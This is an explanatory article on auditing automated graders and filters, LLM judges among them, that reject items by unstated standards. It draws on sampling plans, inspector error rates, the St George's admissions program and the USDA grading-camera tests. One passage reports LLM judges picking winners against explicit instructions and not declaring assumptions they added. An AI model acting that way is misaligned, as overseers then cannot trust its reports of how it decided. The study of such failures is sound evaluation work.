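# Auditing automated graders and filters that reject by unstated standards

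## Graders, filters and the standards they apply

An automated grader is a machine or program that examines items and gives each a grade or verdict. A filter does the same with only two verdicts, keep and discard. Slaughterhouses grade beef carcasses with cameras, testing companies score essays with software, and AI developers filter web pages to choose which ones a language model will learn from. The grader is often a large language model, which reads an answer and a list of criteria and returns a mark. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge.

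An auditor has to distinguish three standards. The intended standard is what the organisation wants to accept and reject, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written specification is the set of requirements that the organisation states to the people whose work or goods it judges. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", for instance a limit of 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre of waste water. The operative standard is the rule that the grader's decisions actually follow, even if nobody has written it down or thought of it. Any part of the operative standard that is not in the written specification is an unstated standard.

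Coursework shows how the three can differ. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of expert writing tasks for language models, includes an assignment for which students had a public rubric while the instructor marked by a longer, private one. The public rubric is the written specification. The private rubric is closer to the intended standard but may not match it fully, since instructors also have expectations they never write down. The operative standard is whatever rule the marks follow, and it might include something the instructor would disown, such as a penalty for long introductions. An unstated standard is not in itself a mistake, since the private criteria may be just what a good answer needs. But students cannot aim at criteria they haven't seen, and the university cannot tell a sound criterion from a prejudice until someone examines the criteria.

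The standard a grader applies can differ greatly from the written one. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to estimate the difference by using regression to calculate how much of the variation in an LLM judge's overall verdicts is accounted for by its scores on the written criteria. The share ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, both older models. The remaining variation can't all be attributed to unstated standards, because erratic marking would also increase it.

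### Right and wrong decisions

A grader that accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Item meets the intended standard | Item fails the intended standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | Valid acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Grader rejects** | False rejection | Valid rejection |

A false rejection is the rejection of an item that meets the intended standard, and a false acceptance is the acceptance of one that fails it. The terms come from industrial measurement, where OIML calls the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and the probability of a false rejection the producer's risk, after the party that usually bears the loss. For a given process and instrument, moving the acceptance limit to reduce one risk generally raises the other.

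OIML defines both errors against the written specification. This works for an electrical resistor, whose buyer wants little more than a resistance between two stated limits. But under this definition, a grader with unstated standards would never count as wrong if it faithfully applied a bad specification, so the table's column headings use the intended standard instead.

To fill in the table, an auditor needs a decision to treat as correct, called the reference judgment. The auditor can easily get one for the resistor by measuring it again with a much more accurate ohmmeter. No comparable instrument exists for the quality of an essay, and most disagreement about auditing begins with the choice of reference judgment.

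### How an unstated standard gets in

A grader can acquire unstated standards when it is built from past decisions. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes a program that a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote to choose which applicants to interview. The staff member studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and of applicants from ethnic minorities regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview solely because of their sex or race. The program turned the panel's existing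 bias into a rule without adding any new bias, and many of the staff did not know what the program contained.

A grader's maker can also introduce an unstated standard through the choice of cut-off. Most graders compute a number before they give a verdict, and someone has to decide where acceptance stops. OIML treats this as a business or policy decision and gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h. The police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit before they issue a ticket. That confidence corresponds to 3.09 standard uncertainties, which puts the threshold at 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. The gap between the limit and the threshold favours the driver here, but the same technique can make acceptance stricter. A manufacturer that fears bad parts can set its acceptance limits inside the permitted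 range, and will then reject some parts that conform. Suppliers who know only the permitted range face an unstated standard.

An LLM judge's cut-off is harder to see because it depends on the choice of model and the wording of the instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models classify 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. Detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models shifted it by as much as 56.1, while accuracy seldom changed much. A good rubric seems to reduce this variation. In the exam-grading experiment of *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variance in scores when the judges had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and differed more between judges.

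A visible feature can also stand in for the quality that matters. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who wants good staff and cannot see quality on an application form but can see past salary. If the employer screens on salary, the standard it actually applies is what earlier employers chose to pay.

Filters for training text have the same structure. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a common type, a small classifier that scores each document by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia, books or journal articles. No such collection is likely to contain every kind of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. The filter favoured writing from larger schools, from cities, and from areas with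 better-educated residents and more expensive homes. OpenAI's researchers had not explained precisely what they meant by "high-quality text". Outsiders often cannot reconstruct such a filter. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of what these filters remove, found that published descriptions were sometimes too vague to replicate exactly and sometimes missing.

Finally, someone may write a test around one correct answer. A quiz program that stores "half past ten" and marks "10:30" wrong imposes a format its author never meant to require. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an LLM judge that compared entries in reference lists with stored correct ones. When an entry gave the preprint's identifier and the stored answer gave the published version's, the judge failed the entry, while a human annotator recognised two versions of the same work and gave partial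 credit. In a sample of 521 fields, the judge failed 158, and the annotator would have given partial credit to 44 of those. Automatic tests of computer programs can likewise fail working code that differs from the solution the test's author had in mind.

### The gap between a quality and its measure

Social scientists have long studied the substitution of features for qualities, under the name of measurement validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their vocabulary to computer systems. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status. To measure a construct, one has to operationalise it, which means using assumptions to link it to things one can observe. Jacobs and Wallach's central complaint is that people who build software tend to treat the construct and its operationalisation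 as the same thing, and so overlook where errors enter.

American health systems use models to pick patients for extra care programs, which are meant for those with the greatest needs. Many of the models predict cost instead of need, on the assumption that patients who cost more are needier. But cost depends on access to care as well as on health, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with comparable needs.

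Jacobs and Wallach set out several tests that would have exposed the problem. A measure has content validity if it captures all of the intended quality and nothing else. Cost fails this test because it also reflects access to care. Discriminant validity means that the measure hasn't accidentally picked up some other quality. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black, fewer than racial disparities in health would suggest. Predictive validity means that the measure predicts related facts that were used in neither the model nor its training, but Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to LLM judges.

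These tests all differ from checking how well the model predicts cost, because a model could forecast next year's bills perfectly and still select the wrong patients.

### Why high agreement can hide the problem

The usual check on a grader is its rate of agreement with human decisions. At St George's that check would have counted in the program's favour, since the panel it agreed with had the same bias. Even comparison with a fair panel might not have revealed the problem. A program that wronged 60 of 2,000 applicants and decided every other case correctly would have agreed with a fair panel 97% of the time. An agreement rate also combines false acceptances and false rejections, so two graders with the same rate can make opposite mistakes.

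Agreement between machines is even weaker evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with others that nobody has properly validated gives "a false sense of security". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two cheaper classifiers on tasks that people had already rated. On all seven sets with graded scales, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On essays by learners of English, the human ratings put 36.3% of the scores at the top two levels, while no LLM judge put more than 4.2% there. Rounding explains some of the gap, because human averages that fell halfway between two levels were rounded up. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they also list shared training and a reluctance to give top marks,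 and their data cannot separate these causes. An auditor who only checked one of these judges against another would not have noticed that both graded more severely than people did.

Human graders also disagree, and a single agreement score can hide this. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the labels of human raters who disagree often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three LLM judges marked Thai bar-exam essays, and all noticed the same missing citation in one answer. They disagreed about which band such an answer belonged in, which the marking regulation does not specify. One examiner was strict on all three contested answers, two were generous on all three, and the LLM judges fell in between. A judge's measured agreement therefore depends on which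 examiner supplies the reference judgment, and the regulation permits both the strict and the generous reading.

A verdict can match a human's even when the written criteria don't support one. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost; the other picks a single option and keeps to twelve words. Each passes two of the four criteria. Under one weighting of the criteria, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30; under another, it loses by the same margin. If the rubric gives no weights, the judge has to supply them, and readers of the verdict will not know that it did. Pan and colleagues then gave six models exact criterion scores and told them to declare such conflicts undecided. The models still picked winners in between 9% and 81% of 1,345 conflicts.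 In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the order was swapped, that answer passed more criteria, although the instructions expressly forbade deciding by majority. Models that reasoned before answering almost never did this (2 violations in 9,720 judgments). But when the rubric left the trade-off open and the model had to read the answers instead of being given scores, GPT-6.1-sol still failed to declare its added assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

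### Why rejected items vanish

A grader's owner can see how accepted items turn out, but usually not rejected ones. The admitted student sits exams, the borrower repays or defaults, the shipped part works or breaks, and a false acceptance tends to lead to a complaint. Statisticians use the term selective labels for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits the formal statement of the problem in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It notes that medicine has long recognized a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, credit, diagnosis and social media moderation among the fields where selective labels occur.

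An audit that checks only accepted items can miss most of a filter's errors. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 items. It accepts 800, 10 of which are bad, and rejects 200, 100 of which are good. The audit would find the filter right 98.75% of the time, but it would not show that half of the rejections are wrong.

St George's looked good by that kind of audit. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and it had a better record than most London schools. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that such percentages mean little without the proportion among applicants, which nobody could obtain because the form had no question about race. The case came to light in December 1986 because two senior lecturers at the school reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination.

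### Three views of what to check against

People who audit graders hold three views about what a machine's decisions should be judged against. The first is that a machine is right when it decides as trained graders would. The second is that it may reject an item only for failing a requirement the organisation has stated in its written specification. The third is that a grade is right when it predicts what the buyer or user will get, so a wheat kernel's appearance matters only as far as it predicts the quality of the flour.

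The views differ on four practical questions. When a machine and human graders give different grades, as cameras and beef graders have done, which should change? How can anyone check rejections when the rejected items tend to disappear? Can an auditor recover an unstated rule from past decisions, or only a rule that happens to fit them? And can AI systems audit graders whose errors they may share?

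## Sampling plans and inspection errors

Manufacturers had to decide how far to trust accept-or-reject decisions long before anyone automated them. Their main tool is acceptance sampling, in which a buyer examines a random sample from a batch and uses it to accept or reject the whole batch. Statisticians can calculate the exact probability of a wrong decision, and researchers have extended the calculation to cover inspectors who make mistakes. The extended calculation usually treats those mistakes as random, but rejections caused by an unstated standard are not random.

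### How a sampling plan works

Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, set out methods that the Bell telephone companies had been developing since 1924. An inspector draws a random sample of n pieces from a batch and checks each one against the specification. If the sample contains no more than c defective pieces, where c is the acceptance number, the buyer accepts the batch. Otherwise, someone inspects every remaining piece and corrects or replaces the bad ones, though many buyers send the batch back instead.

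A sample can lead an inspector to accept a bad batch or reject a good one. Dodge and Romig defined the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting a batch of the worst quality the buyer will tolerate, and set it at 10%. They defined the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting a batch of the factory's normal quality. OIML defines the same two risks for single items.

Many pairs of n and c give the same consumer's risk, so Dodge and Romig looked for the pair that needed the least inspection. In one of their examples, the batches hold 1,000 pieces, the buyer tolerates 3% defects and the factory normally produces 0.45%. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed protects the buyer but fails 28.7% of normal batches. The factory inspects every piece in a failed batch, so it inspects an average of 340 pieces per batch. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gives the same protection but fails only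 4.2% of normal batches, which lowers the average to 205 pieces.

When the batch is much larger than the sample, the binomial formula gives the chance of acceptance:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), summed from d = 0 to d = c

Here p is the batch's true share of defects, and C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d pieces out of n. Each term is the chance of finding exactly d defects in the sample.

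Under a plan with n = 80 and c = 2, the buyer inspects 80 items and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. If 1% of the batch is defective, the sample has a 44.8% chance of containing no defective items, a 36.2% chance of containing one and a 14.4% chance of containing two, so the buyer accepts such a batch about 95% of the time. If 5% of the batch is defective, the buyer accepts it about 23% of the time.

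The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this chance against p. The steeper the curve, the better the plan separates good batches from bad ones. Larger samples make it steeper, and only error-free inspection of the whole batch would make it a vertical drop.

Most buyers take n and c from published tables, such as the American military standard MIL-STD-105E, its civilian counterpart ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, or the international ISO 2859. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains how they work. The buyer looks up a plan by batch size and acceptable quality level, the highest share of defects that buyer and seller have agreed to allow. By convention, a plan should reject about one batch in 20 at that level, and accept only one in 10 at a clearly unacceptable level that the buyer chooses.

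The US government's rules for inspecting food containers, in Title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (reproduced by the website CustomsMobile), include tables of sampling plans. One plan, for an acceptable quality level of 0.25 defects per hundred containers, samples 500 containers and accepts the batch if they have three defects or fewer. According to the rules, this plan accepts about 99% of batches with 0.10 defects per hundred containers and 26% of batches with 1.0. Tightened inspection allows only two defects in a sample of 500, and by the binomial formula it accepts about 12% of batches with 1.0 defects per hundred.

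An inspector can often save work by sampling in two stages. In the comparable two-stage plan, the inspector first opens 228 containers, accepts the batch if there are no defects and rejects it if there are three or more. If there are one or two, the inspector opens another 288 and accepts the batch if the two samples have no more than three defects in total. The rules also include a plan very close to the worked example. It allows up to two defects in a sample of 84 containers, for an acceptable quality level of 1 per hundred.

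Before these tables spread, many companies inspected a fixed percentage of each batch. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* shows why this fails. Suppose the rule is to inspect 10% and allow no defects. A batch that is 4% defective then passes 81% of the time if it holds 50 pieces, and less than 2% of the time if it holds 1,000. Protection depends mainly on the absolute size of the sample, so a careless supplier would benefit from shipping small batches. An auditor who promises to check 1% of a filter's rejections makes the same mistake.

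*Statistical Quality Control* also warns that "defective" in this theory means only that an item fails the specification. Specifications often include a margin of safety, so some defective items would have served their purpose. Dodge and Romig also allowed requirements as loose as "accepted standards of good workmanship", which left the inspector to apply an unwritten standard.

### Adding the inspector's mistakes

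Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspection "never overlooks a defect". A Virginia Polytechnic dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), called this assumption traditional and said that it ignored considerable evidence. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) write in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that the standard tables are still based on it.

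Dropping the assumption takes two more numbers. Let e1 be the false rejection rate, the share of sound items that the inspector rejects, and e2 the false acceptance rate, the share of defective items that the inspector passes. An item can get the label "defective" in two ways. Either it is defective and the inspector catches it, which has probability p(1 − e2), or it is sound and the inspector rejects it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)e1. Adding the two gives the defect rate that the inspector will seem to find:

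apparent defect rate = p(1 − e2) + (1 − p)e1

Replacing p with this apparent rate in the binomial formula gives the plan's real probability of accepting a batch. If the inspector in the worked example wrongly rejects 2% of sound items and misses 15% of defective ones, the batch with 1% defects appears to have 0.85% + 1.98% = 2.83% defects, and the buyer accepts it only about 60% of the time.

| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance, perfect inspector | Apparent defect rate | Chance of acceptance, e1 = 2%, e2 = 15% |
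|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.00% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 2.83% | 60% |
| 2% | 78% | 3.66% | 44% |
| 5% | 23% | 6.15% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 10.30% | 1% |

The 2% chance of rejecting a sound item distorts the results far more here than the 15% chance of missing a defect, because nearly all the items are sound. A batch with no defects fails more than a fifth of the time. If the inspector missed defects but never rejected sound items, the buyer would accept the 1% batch 97% of the time and the 5% batch 33% of the time, fairly close to the original plan.

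An inspector overstates the defect rate when the true rate, p, is below e1/(e1 + e2) and understates it when p is above, where e1 is the false rejection rate and e2 is the false acceptance rate. The two kinds of error cancel at that point, which is about 12% in this example. *Studies on Some Error Prone Attribute Sampling Inspection Plans* (Chakravartty, 2023) tabulates a case with a false rejection rate of 0.5% and a false acceptance rate of 25%. A true rate of 0.5% appears as 0.87%, and a true rate of 20% appears as 15.4%. Auditors can also solve the formula for the true rate, which is one way to correct an acceptance rate measured with an LLM judge.

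False rejections can look like an improvement. In *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, Khan and Duffuaa (2002) calculated the effect of inspection errors under a plan with batches of 4,000, samples of 150 and an acceptance number of 5, where the factory fully inspects any batch that fails. Missed defects raised the share of bad items leaving the factory. Wrongly rejecting 1% of sound items lowered that share but increased the amount of inspection, because more batches failed and were inspected in full. Khan and Duffuaa advise companies to measure their inspectors' errors in designed experiments, train the inspectors if the errors are large, and choose plans that allow for the remaining error.

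### How often human inspectors are wrong

In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues put the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, a figure that goes back to a 1975 collection by Drury and Fox. Only very simple tasks have error rates as low as about one in a thousand. Engineers who design a product often also write its inspection procedure, and according to See and colleagues, they commonly assume that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

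Joseph Juran, one of the founders of modern quality control, estimated that inspecting every item catches about 87% of defects. The blog A Lean Journey, in *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, gives Juran's formula for an inspector's accuracy. A second inspection establishes which of the first inspector's rejects were really sound (k) and which defects the first inspector missed (b). If the first inspector reported d defects, then

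accuracy = (d − k) / (d − k + b)

Suppose an inspector reports 45 defects, 5 of which are actually sound items, and misses 10 real defects. The inspector's accuracy is 40/50, or 80%. A second inspector who finds the same 40 real defects but also rejects 500 sound items scores 80% too, because the formula subtracts false rejections first. It measures only the share of real defects an inspector catches, so a company that ranks its inspectors by it has no reason to notice the 500 false rejections.

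Averages also hide large differences between inspectors. In a 1952 study by Jacobson, listed in Kujawińska and Vogt's *Human Factors in Visual Quality Control* (2015), the effectiveness of inspectors looking for soldering defects ranged from 45% to 100%. In *The Illusion Of Quality*, Scazzero and Longenecker found that inspectors at an electronics company passed a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected. Good inspectors are also hard to select. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Ann Speed describes seven studies of X-ray screening with more than 1,000 officers at 10 American airports. Differences between officers were often much larger than the effects of anything the researchers varied, but no test of eyesight, reasoning or visual search that Speed's team tried explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy in any reasonably sized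 sample.

See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes one of the few experiments to report both kinds of error. In the US nuclear weapons programme, 82 inspectors examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. See considers such a high scrap rate unusual, and inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they reject good parts. Using the inspectors' own confidence ratings to decide which parts needed another look did not make the process effectively more accurate.

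With error rates like these, a sampling plan stops working. A batch with 1% defects would appear to have 35.5%, and one with 5% would appear to have 37.5%. The plan with n = 80 and c = 2 would reject practically every batch, and it would be hard to tell the two batches apart even with a much looser plan. In the 1% batch, about 98% of the parts the inspectors rejected would be sound.

The 35% may not apply to an ordinary production line, because error rates change with the task. In *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, Embrey (1976) reviewed experiments in which people watched for occasional signals. When signals became more frequent, people detected more of them and also raised more false alarms. Studies of inspection gave closely similar results. So when defects are rare, inspectors tend to miss a larger share of them and wrongly reject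 fewer sound items. A test with many planted defects may therefore overstate both the share of defects that inspectors catch at work and the share of sound items they wrongly reject. For the same reason, e1 and e2 are not really constants. When a factory improves its process, its inspectors may start to miss a larger share of the few defects that remain.

Time has a similar effect. Embrey describes Drury's comparison of studies on coins, glass bottles, food and sheet glass. In all of them, inspectors with more time per item rejected more of the faulty items and also more of the good ones. Drury's explanation is that an inspector first searches for anything suspicious and then decides whether it counts as a defect. An inspector with little time misses many flaws but also has less opportunity to object to something harmless. Complexity also affects detection. In 1966, Harris had experts rate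 ten pieces of electronic equipment for complexity, and inspectors found markedly fewer of the defects in the more complex ones.

### What several inspectors can and cannot fix

An obvious remedy for an unreliable inspector is to use several. Aerospace and luxury goods companies sometimes have several people inspect the same sample without seeing one another's verdicts. Maisano and colleagues worked out the operating characteristic curves for such plans. Their example is a fashion house that receives garments in batches of 15, samples three and accepts the batch if no more than one is defective. Five invented inspectors, from a veteran to a nervous beginner, examine the same three garments. Each inspector has individual error rates, which are set at three overall levels.

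The company can treat a garment as sound when most of the five inspectors pass it, or only when all of them do. At the middle level of error, each inspector wrongly rejects between 6% and 30% of sound garments. If their errors are independent, a majority rule lowers the joint false rejection rate to about 4%, while unanimity raises it to about 66%. The majority rule's curve stayed close to a perfect inspector's at low and middle levels of error. Unanimity was reasonable only at the lowest level and otherwise made the plan far too strict. Combining verdicts on each garment gave similar results to letting each inspector judge the whole batch first.

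Maisano and colleagues suggest that the same logic applies to automated quality control, where several sensors take the place of several people. They caution that their model assumes the inspectors' errors are independent. This assumption can fail even when the inspectors never speak to each other, for instance if several tend to misjudge the same type of flaw. It can also fail for panels of expert graders and panels of LLM judges.

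### When errors fall on one kind of item

Real inspectors do make errors that depend on what the item is like. Embrey recounts a case in which two groups of inspectors could not agree how many defects a batch contained. Their microscopes had the same magnification but different resolving power, so one group could see flaws that the other could not. Juran described another pattern, called flinching, in which an inspector who measures an item just outside the limit records it as just inside. Flinching affects only borderline items.

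The apparent defect rate formula cannot represent this, because it gives every sound item the same chance e1 of rejection. More elaborate models let the inspector's performance vary. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance is random. But it describes both kinds by their overall performance, not by which sound items they reject.

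An unstated standard affects which sound items a grader rejects. Suppose a grader examines 1,000 sound items, of which 100 are unusual, such as essays in an uncommon format or working programs that solve the task in an unexpected way. The grader rejects 50 of the unusual items and no others. Its false rejection rate is 5% overall, but 50% for the unusual items and zero for the rest. A grader that made random errors at the same overall rate would reject about 5 of the unusual items and 45 of the rest, so the overall rate alone cannot distinguish the two graders.

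The difference matters a great deal to the people who submit the items. For large batches with no defects and a false rejection rate of 5%, the formula predicts that the plan with n = 80 and c = 2 has a 23% chance of accepting each batch. That is correct if every batch contains the same mixture, with one unusual item in ten. But it is wrong for all ten suppliers if nine send only ordinary items and the tenth sends only unusual ones. The nine will always pass, and the tenth will almost never pass because half of its defect-free sample will be marked defective.

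Adding inspectors does not help much either. If five inspectors each reject 5% of sound items at random, a majority vote cuts the rate to about 0.1%. If each instead rejects half of the unusual items and nothing else, the majority still rejects half of them, even when the inspectors' verdicts on a given item are independent. If each rejects 60% of the unusual items, the majority rejects 68%, because voting strengthens whatever most of the inspectors already tend to do.

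Repeating an inspection can be misleading. A random error usually disappears the second time, so a company can estimate random error by inspecting the same items twice and counting the changed verdicts. But a grader that follows a fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, so software that always rejects an unusual format will look perfectly reliable on this test.

The remaining option is to measure the errors directly on items whose true condition is known, as Khan and Duffuaa recommend, and as Maisano and colleagues do too. Such a test can reveal an unstated standard only if it includes items that the standard affects. If the grader rejects every example of a kind that makes up 1% of sound items, a random test set of 50 sound items has about a 60% chance of containing none of them and so missing the error. A test set made up of typical examples is even less likely to include one.

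Better records also help. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) sets out what records a company should keep to supervise inspection, on the grounds that every inspection result depends on many conditions, whether a person, an instrument or an automatic device produces it. A company that records each item's supplier, format and type can calculate a separate false rejection rate for each group, and a rate of 50% in one of them would be easy to notice. But it can do this only for features it thought to record, and the feature behind an unstated standard may well not be one of them.

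## The view that trained graders set the standard

On this view, a machine is right when it decides as skilled graders would. The argument starts from the fact that little of what graders know has been written down. The quality grade of American beef depends mainly on the animal's maturity and on marbling, the flecks of fat inside the ribeye muscle. The degrees of marbling have names such as "slight", "small" and "modest" and are illustrated with photographs, but a person has to look at a lot of beef to learn exactly what the names mean. Staats (1978), in *Department of Agriculture's Beef Grading*, an audit by the US General Accounting Office, called the quality grade "totally subjective". If only trained graders can apply the specification, it seems natural to check a camera against their judgments.

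Software should be a harder case for this view, since anyone can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI agents, collects real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on the agents' fixes. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four were not told who had written each fix. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check.

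The agents had only one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the rate may well be different now. But the tests clearly didn't check for some things that maintainers care about. They rarely rejected valid fixes. In a small check of failed fixes, covering 27 problems, METR found only one problem where they had.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average fix as about 90% of the way to acceptance, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. To adjust for this, METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34% to 50%. The correction assumes that maintainers reject sound fixes at the same rate whether people or AI wrote them. It is also imprecise, because with only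 47 fixes the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%.

### How USDA approves a grading camera

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has turned the judgment of its best graders into a numerical test. Its *Instrument Approval Process* (Procedure QAD 511), which took effect on 2 June 2025, uses a marbling scale on which each degree spans 100 units, so that "slight" begins at 300, "small" at 400 and "modest" at 500. In young cattle, the Choice grade begins at "small".

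The first test is for repeatability. The maker must supply two instruments of the same kind, and each must pass. Staff place the instrument three times on each of at least 200 stationary sides of beef, covering the full range of marbling. For 95% of the sides, all three scores must lie within 20 units of their mean. Scores of 410, 425 and 455 would fail, because their mean is 430 and the last is 25 units away.

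The second test measures accuracy on a moving line in at least two plants in different regions, with about 2,000 carcasses from each. Three USDA experts independently score every carcass to the nearest 10 units, and their average becomes the official score. USDA drops a carcass if the experts' scores have a standard deviation above 50, or if any one expert is 50 or more units from the average. For example, scores of 400, 420 and 500 average 440, so USDA would drop that carcass because one score is 60 units from the average. USDA then ranks the remaining carcasses by official score and assigns them alternately to a calibration set and a test set. The maker receives the official scores for the calibration set and may use them to adjust the instrument. USDA withholds the test set's scores until the maker has submitted its predictions.

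| Feature | Repeated placement: 95% of carcasses have all three readings within | Moving line: comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Marbling | 20 units of their mean | Average error within 10 units; standard deviation of errors at most 35; slope within 0.075 of zero |
| Ribeye area | 1.5 square inches | 95% within 2.0 square inches; standard deviation at most 1.0; R² at least 0.85 |
| Fat thickness, as preliminary yield grade | 0.4 grade units | 95% within 0.4; average error within 0.125 |
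| Final yield grade | 0.5 grade units | 95% within 0.5; standard deviation at most 0.25 |

The slope limit catches errors that cancel out in an average. An instrument might score lean carcasses too high and richly marbled ones too low, yet have an average error of zero. USDA plots each error against the midpoint of the instrument's score and the experts' score, and a tilted line through the points shows this pattern.

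The yield grade, which predicts how much usable meat a carcass will give, leaves less to the eye:

yield grade = 2.50 + 2.5 × fat thickness + 0.20 × internal fat + 0.0038 × weight − 0.32 × ribeye area

An 850-pound carcass with fat half an inch thick, internal fat equal to 2.5% of its weight and a ribeye of 14 square inches has a yield grade of 3.0. The experts measure the ribeye by laying a grid over it, so someone could show that they had miscounted. They have no grid for marbling, and their average score is the official definition of the right answer.

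An approved camera can still disagree with the experts about many borderline carcasses. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 35, it will put about 28% of the carcasses that the experts score at 420 below the Choice line. USDA tests the camera again in every plant that wants to use it, because some instruments behave differently once they are connected to a plant's data systems. USDA's *Instrument Installation Process* requires imaging at least 50 stationary carcasses with the network connected and again without it, then comparing the camera with experts on at least 500 sides at line speed. This time the standard deviation of the errors must not exceed 20, and at 20 the 28% would fall to about 16%.

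Dropping disputed carcasses makes sense if the aim is a clean measurement of the camera's error. But the error limits then apply only to carcasses on which experts roughly agree, and in use the camera also grades the rest. The plant test is stricter and drops any carcass where one expert's grade is more than 30 units from the average.

### The Knapp test for injectable drugs

Drug makers have to keep particles of glass, metal and fibre out of injectable products. Before a machine can take over the inspection, the company must show that the machine detects known faults at least as well as people do. Companies usually do this with a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma applied the method at its plant in Vernouillet, France.

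LEO Pharma assembled a test kit in which 10% of the containers had a particle and the rest were sound. Five inspectors each checked the kit ten times, giving 50 verdicts on each container. Containers they rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject zone, those they rejected less than 30% of the time formed the acceptance zone, and the rest formed a grey zone. The machine then inspected the kit, and its average rejection rate in the reject zone had to at least match the inspectors' average.

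An invented kit of four containers shows the calculation.

| Container | Inspectors' rejection rate | Zone | Machine's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| B | 80% | Reject | 78% |
| C | 44% | Grey | 100% |
| D | 4% | Acceptance | 90% |

Only containers A and B count toward the score. The inspectors average 88% on them and the machine averages 89%, so the machine passes. Its 90% rejection rate for container D, which people nearly always accept, doesn't affect the result. A machine that rejected every container would pass with a perfect score. The company would soon notice that waste, but a machine whose only mistake was to reject one harmless kind of container could also pass, and its mistake would be much harder to notice.

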